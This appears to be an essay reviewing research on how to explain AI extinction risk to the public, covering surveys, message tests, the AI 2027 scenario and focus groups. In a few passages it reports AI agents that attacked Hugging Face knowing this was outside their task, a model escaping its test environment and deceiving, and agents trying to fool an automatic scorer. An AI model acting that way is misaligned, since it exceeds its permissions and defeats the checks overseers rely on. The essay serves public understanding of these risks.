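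Specialists often don't know about "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work or study in AI and found that 63% had at most heard the term. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

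Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they do not know this research. But experts who are already worried may instead be more likely to study it. Field gave each participant one of four articles, including a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell and a mainstream article that did not mention the danger, and participants' views hardly changed. Only 87 people got past that stage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

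An explanation of a mechanism can also sound technical and still mislead. Wilson's text compares AI to a genie that takes wishes too literally. A listener who therefore expects only misunderstandings would look for the wrong fault in the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which knew that the attack was outside their task.

The best-known recent detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, month by month, how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the AI it produces. A scenario connects steps that an abstract argument leaves separate, and it describes specific events that critics can check. But like any specific plan, it gives the listener more details to doubt.

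The blogger who wants plausible premises says that many people stop listening when they hear about microscopic robots or an AI that rapidly redesigns itself, which he considers worse than doubt. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make a similar objection to *AI 2027* in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story that depends on it feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They also think that talk of extinction makes people defensive because it reminds them of their own death.

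Researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Every message was a short statement, so the study didn't test whether far-fetched details put people off. It also only ranked messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked ones may have had some effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, in which headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present ones.

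A scenario might be more persuasive if listeners were in it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people use AI to write a story about their own lives in a future with different policies on science funding and satellite security. The risk felt closer to them than to people who read a standard short story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. At 0.36, the average participant felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the comparison group did. Support for the related policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

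Nobody in that experiment wrote about superintelligence, which is harder to imagine affecting one's own life than a broken satellite. A scenario that feels close is also risky because people may remember it as a forecast. If someone ties the whole claim that superintelligence may be dangerous to the year in the title of *AI 2027*, an uneventful 2027 will look to them like a refutation.

**Documented incident.** The most striking evidence that describing a real incident persuades people comes from focus groups, not an experiment. In July 2026, the political research firm Engagious told conservatives and liberals that the heads of AI companies were worried about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm instead described the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related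 findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible.

Engagious had changed other parts of the script too, and it gives no sample sizes, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The same participants supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in internet searches. Famous warnings about extinction had little effect on searches for "AI regulation", which rose only when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

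An incident has the advantage of having actually happened, but the short version people hear may be wrong in important ways. When Engagious described a model "escaping" its test environment and engaging in deception, participants started talking about *Terminator* and *2001*, although the script itself had mentioned Hollywood. The agents METR described were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The incident supports premise 2 but is weak evidence for premise 3, because people stopped the agents and investigated them afterwards.

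No large randomised experiment seems to have compared all four kinds of explanation. Wilson's study had no text built around an incident, and the focus groups never compared an incident with an analogy or a mechanism.

### Whether the listener has understood

Nearly all these studies measured how worried people were or how likely they thought disaster was, not how well they understood the argument. A person who has just watched a frightening video may give a higher number without being able to say what a capability gap is. In Alexander's experiment, the essays stressed different steps of the argument, but none clearly did better than the others on any step. Alexander suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers. Hou and colleagues' reading tests checked whether people had followed the articles, but not whether they could reason about the danger.

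Understanding the claim can also make people less worried. Someone who thought it was about robots that hate people might relax after learning what it actually is. Another person might become more worried after learning the same thing, and the two changes would cancel out in an average.

A better test would ask questions that a frightened but confused listener would get wrong:

1. Where does the comparison with chess fail? (A good answer might be that people start with the power stations, or that chess does not explain why the two sides are in conflict.)
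2. Could a superintelligence beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses? (No, because the game leaves no room for better play.)
3. Does the argument predict disaster if a very capable AI shares people's aims? (No, because premise 2 is then false.)
4. What might a critic say an AI would lack, however clever it was? (Money, allies or legal standing, for example.)
5. Which premise do you find least convincing, and what evidence would change your mind?

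The first question is especially useful after an analogy, because listeners who can't say where the analogy fails may remember it without understanding its point. The last question has no correct answer. Someone who rejects premise 1 and gives a relevant reason has understood the claim and should get full credit.

Researchers could randomly assign people to read an analogy, an explanation of a mechanism, a scenario, an account of an incident, or an unrelated text of the same length. They would ask separately about concern and understanding, have the answers graded by people who did not know which text each participant had read, and repeat the questions a month later. Five groups of 400 would be enough to detect fairly small differences. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average. Paying 2,000 participants the same amount would cost $33,000.
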